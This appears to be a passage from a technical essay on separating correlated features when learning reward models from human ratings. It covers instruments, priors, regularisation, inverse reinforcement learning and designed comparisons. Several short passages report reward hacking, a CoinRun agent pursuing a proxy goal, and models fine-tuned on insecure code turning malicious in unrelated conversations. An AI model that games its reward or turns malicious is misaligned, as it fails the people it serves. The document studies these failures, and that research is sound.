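A randomly assigned prompt is rarely a good instrument for a feature such as conciseness. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. Randomly switching between these tasks changes both how concise the answers are and how much raters value conciseness. The second effect violates the exclusion restriction, which requires the prompt to affect raters' choices only through how concise the answers are.

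Randomly assigning raters prevents confounding, but it can't serve as an instrument for a feature of the answers, because a stricter rater changes only the rating. Economists can use the random assignment of judges to court cases as an instrument because a stricter judge changes the sentence whose effect they want to study.

Choosing the model at random is more promising. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes a design in which two language models each answer a prompt, and the user sees and rates one answer, chosen at random. The paper also treats a random change to a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), such as an added request to be friendly, as an instrument for friendliness. But a friendlier answer may also be longer or less frank, and a rater may respond to any of these differences. With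 21 models there are up to 20 independent contrasts, which could in principle separate 20 features. The developer would still have to list every feature that matters to raters and differs between the models.

Athey and colleagues' main method uses the randomness that language models already have. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so each conversation is a small experiment. The developer records the answer the user saw, another the user could have seen, and their relative probabilities. The analysis uses only pairs that differ in the feature of interest, which removes confounding even from traits that nobody recorded. The unseen answer also provides a check, because it cannot have affected the rating. If its features help predict the rating after accounting for the same features of the answer shown, something else links the user to the kind of answer the model produces.

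This method does not isolate a feature from its companions. In Athey and colleagues' running example, a language model writes appeals for loans, and the more concrete of two appeals may also tell more of a story. If each extra point of concreteness comes with $\delta$ extra points of storytelling, a simple version of their formula gives a weight of

$$w_1 + w_2\delta$$

for concreteness. This is the same expression as in omitted-variable bias, even though random assignment has removed all confounding by the reader's traits. To learn $w_1$ alone, the analyst needs pairs that differ in concreteness and match in storytelling. If the model always changes the two together, there are no such pairs.

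Athey and colleagues argue that a platform needs to know the combined effect if it plans to steer the same algorithm towards more concrete appeals. That seems right, as long as concreteness and storytelling continue to go together. A developer who trains a new system to maximise the estimated reward cannot assume they will, for the same reasons that it was unsafe to maximise the hospital's combined weight of 0.8.

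Random style changes meant to shift one feature usually shift others too. *RATE* (2024) measures how an attribute of a text affects a reward model's score by having a language model rewrite answers to change that attribute. It warns that a rewrite that turns a negative film review into a positive one may also change other attributes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) produces the variation by steering a model's internal features. It finds that simple estimates of the effects are still badly biased, because a text carries other content along with the feature of interest, and proposes a statistical correction.

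### A proposal against reward hacking

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes instruments as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high learned reward without giving people what they want. Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. Dividing the template's covariance with preference by its covariance with the response would then give the effect of true quality, separate from the effects of surface features such as length and bullet points.

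The example seems to fail both the relevance and exclusion conditions. A template that changes the format but not the content probably does little to shift quality, so relevance fails. Exclusion fails because the template changes surface features, and the proposal is needed because raters respond to those. Random templates look more useful for estimating how much raters weigh format. If the templates left the content alone, a developer could then subtract format's contribution from the reward.

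Fokoué's argument for the remedy is theoretical, and no one seems to have published a test of instruments on a reward model fitted to human preferences. Recent causal work on preferences mostly uses other methods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to separate, within the model's internal representation, the factors that determine the reward from those that merely accompany it. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) adjusts for confounders, on the grounds that randomised trials in every relevant setting would cost too much. Athey and colleagues' work weakens this objection to randomised trials, since language models produce random variation whenever they sample an answer, and recording a second answer is fairly cheap.

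### Tests in imitation learning

Instruments have worked better in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. A gust pushes the craft to the left and is still turning it left at the next moment, so the recordings show left turns when the craft is already on the left. A system that copies the recorded actions may learn to turn further left, which the pilot never intended.

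Swamy and colleagues use the craft's earlier position as an instrument for its current position. The earlier position is relevant because it predicts the current one, and it is independent of a gust that had not yet started. Exclusion holds if the pilot responds only to where the craft is now.

"Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise" proposes two algorithms. DoubIL uses a simulator to generate a new current position from the earlier one, so that the simulated position is unaffected by the noise in the recorded data, such as a gust of wind. It then fits the recorded actions to the simulated positions. ResiduIL needs no simulator and instead trains the imitator against an opponent that tries to predict the imitator's errors from the earlier position, stopping when the opponent no longer can. Both algorithms came closer to the expert than plain copying did in three simulated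 control tasks. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert in the two tasks that involved walking robots.

Swamy and colleagues added the noise themselves, so they knew how long it lasted and which earlier states were valid instruments. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) made each disturbance affect three consecutive actions instead of two. The state one step back was then no longer independent of the disturbance, and the performance of both algorithms fell substantially. They propose a statistical test for finding a state far enough back. They prove that in linear models the test can detect invalid instruments if some of the noise is non-Gaussian, but if all of it is Gaussian, invalid instruments also pass.

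*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers experts who know things the imitator does not. For example, airline staff who set ticket prices know about seasonal demand that is missing from the data, while fluctuating costs they don't know about also affect the price. The method uses the history up to some earlier point as the instrument, and it outperformed previous methods in simulations. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses instruments to learn how an environment responds to actions when hidden factors influenced the recorded actions.

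It is unclear how much of this carries over to preferences. In the quadcopter example, the instrument comes from the order of events, but separate comparisons between pairs of answers have no such order. Conversations do have one, so a developer might try to use the features of an earlier answer as an instrument for those of a later one. But users remember earlier answers, so an irritating first reply could directly lower the rating of the next one.

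### Weak instruments

A weak instrument shifts the feature only slightly, so the Wald estimator divides by a small number. Suppose ordinary rating error has a variance of 1 and the hospital observes 5,000 afternoons with a reminder and 5,000 without. If reminders add 0.5 check-ins, the standard error of the weight is about 0.05. If they add 0.05, the standard error is about 0.5, which is too large to estimate a weight of 0.2.

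Violations of exclusion also cause larger errors when the instrument is weak. If the instrument directly changes the rating by $\lambda$ and shifts the feature by $\pi$, the estimated weight is wrong by $\lambda/\pi$. Suppose a reminder makes nurses slightly brisker, which lowers the rating by 0.02. The estimated weight is then too low by 0.04 if reminders add 0.5 check-ins, but by 0.4 if they add 0.05.

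Combining many weak experiments introduces a further bias, because random assignment balances confounders only approximately in groups of limited size. Suppose the hospital runs many small experiments on check-ins, each with $n$ relatives. Let the experiments' true effects on check-ins have a variance of $s^2$, and let check-ins otherwise have a variance of 1. With the anxious relatives from the earlier example, Peysakhovich and Eckles' formula implies that as the number of experiments grows, the estimate approaches

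$$0.2 - \frac{0.64}{1+ns^2}$$

If $s$ is zero, the experiments have no effect and the result is the confounded −0.44. With 100 relatives per experiment and $s = 0.1$, the result is −0.12, which still has the wrong sign. With $s = 0.5$, it is about 0.18. Larger or stronger experiments reduce the bias, but adding more experiments of the same size does not remove it.

Peysakhovich and Eckles therefore discard experiments whose measured effect on the features could easily be due to chance. This leaves less data but can reduce the bias. They tested the method in simulations based on 798 test groups from Facebook's experiments, with causal effects they chose, and it beat ordinary two-stage least squares. A developer who reused hundreds of small changes to a chatbot as instruments would face the same problem.

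In imitation learning, a valid instrument often has to be weak. If a gust lasts longer, the imitator has to use a position from further back in time as its instrument, and that position predicts the current one less well. Swamy and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both find that this makes the expert's behaviour harder to recover. Economists commonly test an instrument's strength with the first stage's F statistic, which for a single instrument is the squared ratio of the estimated shift to its standard error. By an old rule of thumb, a value below 10 is a warning that the instrument may be too weak.

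### Whose weights does an instrument reveal?

If raters have different weights, an instrument gives most influence to the raters for whom it moves the feature most. For a rater $i$ with weight $w_i$, whose records the instrument shifts by $\pi_i$, the Wald estimator approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi_iw_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi_i]}$$

Economists call this a local average effect. The usual interpretation requires that the instrument never move the feature in opposite directions for different people. Otherwise some people's weights would count negatively in the average.

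Suppose each check-in is worth 1 point to anxious relatives, who make up a fifth of the total, and nothing to the others. The average weight is 0.2. Nurses already visit the patients of anxious relatives often, so a reminder adds only 0.1 check-ins for them and 0.6 for everyone else. The reminder then gives an estimate of

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1\times1 + 0.8\times0.6\times0}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.6} = 0.04$$

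Suppose the hospital instead gives randomly chosen relatives a card inviting them to request check-ins. If the card adds one check-in for anxious relatives and 0.1 for the others, the estimate is about 0.71. Both instruments are valid, and each gives a correct estimate for the people whose check-ins it changed, but neither estimate is close to the average of 0.2.

The same could happen with a chatbot. Athey and colleagues note that a system prompt asking for friendliness makes answers friendlier on average, but not in every conversation. If the prompt makes answers about relationships warmer but barely changes answers to homework questions, the estimate will mostly reflect the tastes of people who ask about relationships.

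Differences between raters also make it harder to detect a bad instrument. When there are more instruments than features, economists often check whether different instruments give the same answer. If raters differ, the reminder and the card can give different answers even though both are valid. A developer who sees only the figures of 0.04 and 0.71 cannot tell whether one instrument violates exclusion or whether the two shifted the feature for different raters.

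## Priors: deciding by assumption what the data leave open

If reported relief equals relief in every record and no instrument can separate them, the hospital can still obtain a separate weight for each by adding information that the ratings do not contain, or an assumption in its place. Such an addition is called a prior. Leamer (1973) gave the problem a Bayesian interpretation in *Multicollinearity*. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights and revises it as data arrive.

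The revision multiplies the prior probability of each pair of weights by the probability of the ratings under that pair. Take two pairs, $w$ and $w'$, that both lie in the identified set. They predict the ratings equally well, so

$$\frac{P(w\mid \text{data})}{P(w'\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(\text{data}\mid w')\,P(w')} = \frac{P(w)}{P(w')}$$

If the hospital initially thought weights of (0.8, 0) were three times as plausible as (0, 0.8), it will still think so after a million ratings. The data determine only which line the weights lie on, so their probable position on that line depends on the prior. Ratings of these records cannot correct a mistaken prior about how the weight is split between the two features, so the hospital needs to know where the prior came from and what other evidence could show it to be wrong.

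A prior can sometimes come from a second dataset. Pesaran and Smith mention Leamer's later remark that a Bayesian estimate amounts to pooling two samples, as James Tobin did in 1950 when he combined a survey of many households with figures for the whole economy over time. A hospital could take its prior from a ward where some patients cannot speak. If it has no such ward, its prior works like an imaginary dataset, and someone has to justify the records it assumes.

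### What remains of the prior after unlimited data

Pesaran and Smith work out what happens to the estimates under perfect collinearity. Suppose reported relief always equals relief, but only relief matters, so the true weights on relief and reported relief are (1, 0). The analyst gives the two weights independent normal priors, centred on zero with the same spread. As ratings accumulate, the estimated weights converge to (0.5, 0.5).

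The prior probability falls with distance from (0, 0), equally fast in every direction. The data rule out every point off the line $w_1+w_2=1$. The point on that line nearest to (0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), so the prior along the line is highest there and symmetric around it.

The same reasoning gives the general result. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the prior means, and let $\beta = w_1+\varphi w_2$ be the combination that the data determine. The estimates approach

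$$\hat w_1 = m_1 + \frac{\beta - m_1 - \varphi m_2}{1+\varphi^2}, \qquad \hat w_2 = m_2 + \frac{\varphi\,(\beta - m_1 - \varphi m_2)}{1+\varphi^2}$$

The numerator contains the error in the prior means' combined weight. The data correct only that error. An analyst who starts with means of (1, 0) will end with the right answer, but one who starts with (0, 1) will end with (0, 1) and fit the data equally well.

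If the analyst is surer of one weight than of the other, the data also change the less certain weight more. For example, if both prior means are zero and the prior variance for report is a ninth of the variance for relief, the estimates approach 0.9 for relief and 0.1 for report.

A full Bayesian analysis does show that the individual weights remain uncertain. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, unlimited data reduce it only to about 0.71, whereas the standard deviation of an identified weight would shrink towards zero. But a developer who keeps only the estimate of 0.5 will not see this uncertainty.

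Pesaran and Smith also formalise the case, mentioned earlier, in which the correlation approaches one as the dataset grows. They call it highly collinear. With $T$ records, they write

$$x_{2t} = \varphi x_{1t} + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt T}\,v_t$$

where $v_t$ varies independently of relief. The typical gap between relief and report shrinks as records accumulate, at just the rate that keeps the sum of the squared gaps roughly constant. The evidence about the split therefore stops growing. Its strength is $\lambda^2 = \delta^2\sigma_v^2/\sigma^2$, which is roughly the sum of the squared gaps divided by the variance of the rating error.

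With the true weights and priors of the example, and a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the estimated weight on relief tends to a random quantity with

$$\text{mean } 1-\frac{1}{\lambda^2+2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2+2}$$

Suppose $\lambda^2$ is 2 and the rating error has a variance of 1. A $\lambda^2$ of 2 is as much evidence as two records in which the patient misreported by one point. The estimate has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35. One hospital might collect a million records and get an estimate of 0.4, while another with the same kind of patients and raters gets 1.1.

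To detect this, Pesaran and Smith suggest recalculating $\lambda^2$ as the dataset grows. If the weights are strongly identified, $\lambda^2$ should rise in proportion to the number of records. They tried this on monthly American stock returns from 1871 to 2017, using the dividend yields of the previous two months as the collinear predictors. Relative to the number of months, $\lambda^2$ fell over most of the period, which suggests that the data only weakly identify each yield's separate effect. A hospital could run the same check on its existing labels before paying for more.

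### Ridge and lasso

Many analysts use priors without calling them that. When fitting the weights, ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, and lasso adds one proportional to $|w_1|+|w_2|$. Ridge gives the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on zero, and lasso does the same under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. When data are plentiful and the penalty is small, the penalty mainly chooses among weights that fit equally well.

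With true weights of (1, 0) and equal scales, ridge splits the weight evenly because $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is half of $1^2+0^2$. The lasso penalty is exactly 1 for every division of the weight into two non-negative parts, so the result depends on details of the software, even though lasso is known for picking one feature and dropping the other.

A difference in scale breaks the tie. Suppose the hospital stores reported relief on a thirty-point scale, so that $x_2 = 3x_1$. A weight of one third on report now fits as well as a weight of 1 on relief, with a third of the penalty. Lasso therefore puts all the weight on report.

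| Rule | Weights if $x_2 = x_1$ | Share of reward from report | Weights if $x_2 = 3x_1$ | Share of reward from report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% |
| Lasso | Any non-negative split | Undetermined | (0, 0.33) | 100% |
| Fixing $w_2 = 0$ | (1, 0) | 0% | (1, 0) | 0% |

Analysts often rescale features to have the same spread before applying either penalty, so that the choice of units doesn't determine the result. But rescaling adds another assumption, that a typical change in one feature is as likely to matter as a typical change in another. If two features are nearly but not perfectly collinear, lasso tends to keep whichever predicts the ratings slightly better, and in a small dataset that difference can be due to chance.

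Lasso's prior is more than a convenience if people really do care about few things. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, start from that assumption. Suppose that only $k$ of $d$ features affect people's choices. Without using this fact, the best achievable squared error after $n$ comparisons is proportional to $d/n$. With it, the error is proportional to

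$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

For 2,048 features of which 92 matter, the second figure is about a seventh of the first, leaving constants aside.

They tested the idea on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The lasso penalty improved accuracy on new pairs by at least 3 per cent when they trained only the last layer of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, and by 0.9 per cent when they trained the whole network. On one of the two datasets, the penalty kept about 4.5 per cent of the 2,048 internal features after 800 comparisons and about 7.5 per cent after 3,200.

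These gains are in prediction. The formula measures error only in the reward gaps between the compared answers, so it does not count mistakes that leave those gaps unchanged. Yao and colleagues also prove a result about the weights themselves, but it requires a condition that perfectly collinear features violate. Sparsity can also be a poor assumption about values. If patients deserve both to get relief and to be heard, a method that looks for the shortest list of valued features may drop one of the two.

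### The prior that comes with the training procedure

A developer who adds no penalty still has a prior, because the training procedure has to stop somewhere in the identified set. Gradient descent favours the feature with the larger scale, as in the earlier example of reported relief on a hundred-point scale. Every update to the weights is a multiple of $(1, \varphi)$, so they move in a straight line from their starting point, perpendicular to the identified line, and stop at the nearest point on it.

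Pesaran and Smith's formula gives the same point when the starting weights replace the prior means. If $x_2 = 3x_1$ and training starts from zero, the developer therefore gets the ridge regression answer of (0.1, 0.3), even without knowing about ridge regression, and 90 per cent of the credit goes to reported relief.

Starting from a trained model changes the prior. Suppose an earlier model has weights of (1, 0), where the second weight is for a patient's report of relief. New ratings, with both features on equal scales, show that the two weights should sum to 0.8. Gradient descent lowers each weight by 0.1 and ends at (0.9, −0.1). The new model therefore treats a report of relief as slightly bad, although no rater expressed that view.

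The optimiser also matters. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales the adjustments so that in this example both weights move by the same amount. Starting from zero with $x_2 = 3x_1$, they end at (0.25, 0.25), and report's share falls from 90 to 75 per cent.

Extra layers can push the other way. In a very simple two-layer network, each weight is the product of two equal parameters. A weight then grows at a rate proportional to its current size as well as to the scale of its feature, so an early lead compounds. If both weights start at 0.001, they satisfy

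$$\frac{w_2}{0.001} = \left(\frac{w_1}{0.001}\right)^3$$

throughout training. They reach the line $w_1+3w_2=1$ at about (0.007, 0.331), where report has over 99 per cent of the credit.

In a larger network, the counterpart of $\varphi$ is how strongly the internal representation responds to a property. A number that a patient states is easy to read off a text, while the network may have to infer the relief she feels from scattered clues. We would therefore expect the network to rely on the report. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, fits this pattern, though running right may have been easier to learn for other reasons.

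Language models also have a prior from their earlier training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues describe a possible sign of it in *Inoculation Prompting* (not the paper with the same short title that tested judgements of sentiment). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. On other kinds of question, the model then answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. Because the training data were evenly split, the imbalance probably came from the model's existing tendencies or from chance in training.

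### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a general preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish a person's values from her mistakes. Such a preference works well in science and might seem the least arbitrary choice if some prior is unavoidable.

Suppose that raters consistently prefer records with more reported relief. They may value the report itself, or they may value only relief and trust reports too much. Every choice depends on both a value and a way of acting on it, but an observer sees only the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call the way of acting a planner, $p$. It maps a reward function $R$ to behaviour $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour, because a planner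 may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

Observing people in more situations doesn't remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and three absurd explanations still fit:

- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what she does, and succeeds perfectly.
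- The person values the opposite of what she does, and fails perfectly.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the three absurd explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines, so all three are among the simplest available. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also adds little to its length. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ account for someone's behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

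The other half of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture, is that the sensible explanation is longer. It has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so behaviour alone may not show which actions are mistakes.

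The argument may prove too much. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and use laws of nature that do nothing. This description would also be nearly as short as the shortest one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The conjecture is also open to doubt. A very long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, and the sensible explanation might be that shortest one if people really do have goals and pursue them imperfectly.

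These objections weaken the conjecture more than the result about reversed values, which does not depend on it. A developer can easily rule out reversed values by assuming that people usually do better than the worst they could do, but that assumption does not come from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and they expect that a few simple ones might be enough to let a system learn the rest from data. The physics comparison is also incomplete, because two descriptions that predict the same events are equally good for forecasting, but a system that maximises the reversed reward would do the opposite of what people want.

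Economists face a version of the same problem when they infer preferences from a series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward that always fits the decisions, in which the value of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward doesn't explain the decisions, and it can make wrong predictions when the environment changes. Economists and computer scientists have different aims, so they rule out such solutions with different assumptions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they may assume a certain kind of randomness in behaviour or require that the reward support particular later uses.

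### Assumptions about how people err

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose better actions more often. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same assumption to comparisons, so a consistent mistake counts as a preference.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the mistakes from data as well. They simulated people moving around a grid with rewards and hazards. Some were short-sighted, others were overconfident or underconfident about the risk of slipping, and others gave in to nearby temptations. They then trained a neural network to learn how these people planned.

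Even when Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, reversed values still fitted every task, so they tried two further assumptions. One was that people are close to optimal. The other was that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks and can learn the person's biases there, then correct for them elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same strategy for a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Because the reward is known, the server's choices are evidence about the server's beliefs.

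Learning the biases could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that developers would need an approach between learning everything and assuming specific biases.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments, better models of people consistently led to better inferred rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions on how far behaviour can depart from each standard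 model before reward inference fails.

### Telling the model what matters

People can also say what they value, which gives a developer evidence that their choices don't provide. In the optimistic scenario in Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), a developer labels a few examples of preferences and biases, and the system learns enough from them to interpret psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about what they want.

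In the pessimistic scenario, the labels do not generalise. Armstrong argues that letting irrelevant numbers influence a price is formally very close to having a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias, for example. If biases have so little in common, a system may sort the labelled examples correctly and go wrong everywhere else. More labels would then move the errors without removing them. Sammy Martin, commenting on the post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect the two differently. If raters prefer records with high reports when they judge quickly but not when they reflect, the difference is evidence of a bias, though someone still has to decide which judgement to trust.

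*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses short instructions to determine which features matter. In one example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a person, a table and a laptop, and a human demonstrates the preferred path. The path might both keep away from the laptop and stay close to the person, so the demonstration alone cannot show which of these the human cares about, but adding an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" can.

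A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. During training, the system adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its output changes. For the hospital's linear reward, this has a simple form. Suppose the language model marks reported relief as irrelevant. Adding noise $\varepsilon$, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, changes the reward by $w_2\varepsilon$, so the average penalty is proportional to

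$$\mathbb{E}\,|w_2\,\varepsilon| = \tfrac12|w_2|$$

This is lasso's penalty applied only to the feature that the language model rejected. On the line $w_1+w_2=1$, it leads to (1, 0), however small the penalty is. It works by adding invented records in which the report changes but relief does not, and it assumes that the value stays the same. That assumption comes from the language model, and no rater judges the invented records.

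In simulation, Hwang and colleagues drew human preferences from 242 possibilities. Their method chose the better of two paths up to 15 per cent more often than an older method that only gave the instruction to the reward model as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, where the paths their learned reward selected had a 44.8 per cent smaller shortfall from the best available path than the older method's paths. With perfectly accurate markings, the shortfall was 59.4 per cent smaller.

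The markings contained two kinds of mistake. When instructions were clear, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of those it marked as relevant were not. This error is fairly mild, because it only leaves an irrelevant feature without a penalty. When instructions were deliberately vague, such as "Stay away", a second language model tried to complete them by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and it found the intended meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. With the completed instructions, the first model failed to mark about 12 per cent of the relevant numbers, so the penalty discouraged the reward model from using something that mattered.

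Demonstrations can partly correct such mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked numbers, performance with the language model's markings was poor, but the softer penalty let the reward model keep using a number if the demonstrations strongly supported it. On the ward, the ratings could not correct the language model if it wrongly marked relief as irrelevant, because the weights would move to (0, 1) and still fit every rating perfectly.

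Reasons and written principles can supply the same kind of information. For example, a developer can use raters' stated reasons to set the prior means. A hospital could also write down the principle that patients' reports matter as evidence of pain, and explain that patients sometimes keep quiet about pain. The explanation is useful because it covers cases the principle doesn't mention, such as a patient who says she is fine after staff have pressed her to say so. But raters may misdescribe their motives, and the people who write a principle may not speak for the patients. To test either source, the hospital would need people's judgements of cases where relief and report differ.

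### Steering which trait a model learns

A developer can also try to tell a language model which part of its training data to disregard. Tan and colleagues rewrote answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with an added instruction, "You always speak in Spanish", and removed it for the test. The model answered almost entirely in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

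The training answers were identical, so the instruction determined which habit the model kept. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The method therefore relies on what the model has already learned. In a further experiment, they first taught the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit instruction. A similar association between a character named Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

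The method also worked on a more serious pair of traits. Models that learn to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Instructing them to be malicious during training almost eliminated this effect, and they still learned to write insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention malicious behaviour did not help.

The suppressed trait can return. Some prompts at test time still brought out malicious answers, including prompts that were not in the training data and did not ask for malice. Suppressing Spanish made GPT-4.1, but not Qwen, worse at learning to write in capitals. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so they do not show how the method would work when a model is trained to maximise a reward.

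Relief and report pose a harder problem than Spanish and capitals, which a model can detect separately and learn to produce separately. Relief and report are two possible explanations of a single rating. If a developer tells a reward model during training that raters go by the report, that instruction could account for every choice and leave nothing from which to learn the value of relief.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, acts on the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. The developer finds a direction in the internal representation that corresponds to an unwanted concept and removes activity along it during training. In the hospital's linear model, this means setting reported relief to zero while fitting the weights. If both weights start at zero, the weight on reported relief stays there and gradient descent reaches (1, 0).

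The information comes from the developer's judgement about which direction to remove. If the network has blended relief and report into one direction, removing it takes away both, and the mistake is easy to notice because the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons will drop. If the developer removes relief and keeps report, accuracy will not drop, so the mistake is harder to notice.

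## Designed variation: comparisons built to separate the features

The hospital can write new records to find out how people judge cases where relief and report differ. In one, a patient's pain falls by three points and she tells nobody. In another, her pain stays the same but she reports three points of relief. Designed variation means constructing examples like these to separate features that normally occur together.

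The ordinary records have already shown that the two weights add up to 0.8. In the new pair, the records differ by 3 in relief and by −3 in reported relief, so the reward gap is $3(w_1 - w_2)$. Suppose 77 per cent of raters prefer the silent relief. Since $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, the gap is 1.2, and the hospital now has two equations:

$$w_1 + w_2 = 0.8, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 0.4$$

The solution is a weight of 0.6 for relief and 0.2 for report. If all the value lay in the report, only about 8 per cent of raters would prefer the silent relief, so ten choices would usually be enough to rule that out. A hundred choices would give each weight a standard error of about 0.04.

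A prior could also have divided the 0.8 between the two features, but here the division comes from the raters, who could have contradicted the developer's expectations. Because the hospital sets both features directly, it doesn't have to look for instruments that satisfy the rank condition. Assigning the pairs to raters at random would also prevent confounding by the raters' anxiety.

### Every combination of the features

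A factorial design combines every level of each feature with every level of the others. If relief and reported relief can each be 0 or 3 points, there are four possible records and six possible pairs. The table gives the share of raters expected to choose record A under each of two sets of weights that fit the hospital's original data equally well.

| Record A (relief, report) | Record B (relief, report) | Choose A if weights are (0.6, 0.2) | Choose A if weights are (0.2, 0.6) |
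|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 92% | 92% |
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 86% | 65% |
| (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 65% | 86% |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 77% | 23% |
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) | 65% | 86% |
| (3, 3) | (0, 3) | 86% | 65% |

The predictions agree only in the top row, which is also the only row that resembles the original records. They differ most when silent relief is compared with an unfounded report.

The full set of pairs can also show whether the linear reward is wrong. In the third and fifth rows, record A has three more points of reported relief than record B and the same actual relief, so a linear reward gives the same percentage for both rows. But if raters value a report only when it is true, they will choose record A more often in the fifth row, where the patient really does feel better, than in the third. Statisticians call this an interaction between features. A hospital that tested only silent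 relief against an unfounded report could not detect it.

Factorial designs grow quickly with the number of features. Ten two-level features give 1,024 records and 523,776 pairs, so in practice researchers select a small fraction of the pairs. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) studies which pairs to select when two-level features may interact.

Comparisons that vary both features are usually more efficient than comparisons that vary one at a time, because each choice provides information about both weights instead of one. If choices are close to even and the features don't interact, 50 choices split between the differences (3, 3) and (3, −3) determine the weights as precisely as 100 choices split between (3, 0) and (0, 3).

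### Choosing the most informative pairs

A developer who can afford only a few hundred comparisons needs a way to rank possible designs. The usual tool is the information matrix. For the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, it is

$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$$

where $d_i$ contains the differences between the two records' features and $p_i$ is the probability that raters choose the first record. With two features, the area of the region of weights that remain plausible is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$. A D-optimal design is one that maximises this determinant.

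Suppose the hospital uses $n_1$ ordinary pairs with a difference of (1, 1) and $n_2$ designed pairs with a difference of (1, −1). Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the values of $p(1-p)$ in the two kinds of pair. Then

$$\det M = 4\,n_1n_2\,v_1v_2$$

Without designed pairs, the determinant is zero and the plausible region is infinitely long, however many ordinary pairs there are. For a total of 100 pairs, the determinant is largest with 50 ordinary and 50 designed. The plausible region is then about a fifth as large as with 99 ordinary pairs and one designed pair. A hospital that already has thousands of ordinary pairs should spend its whole remaining budget on designed ones.

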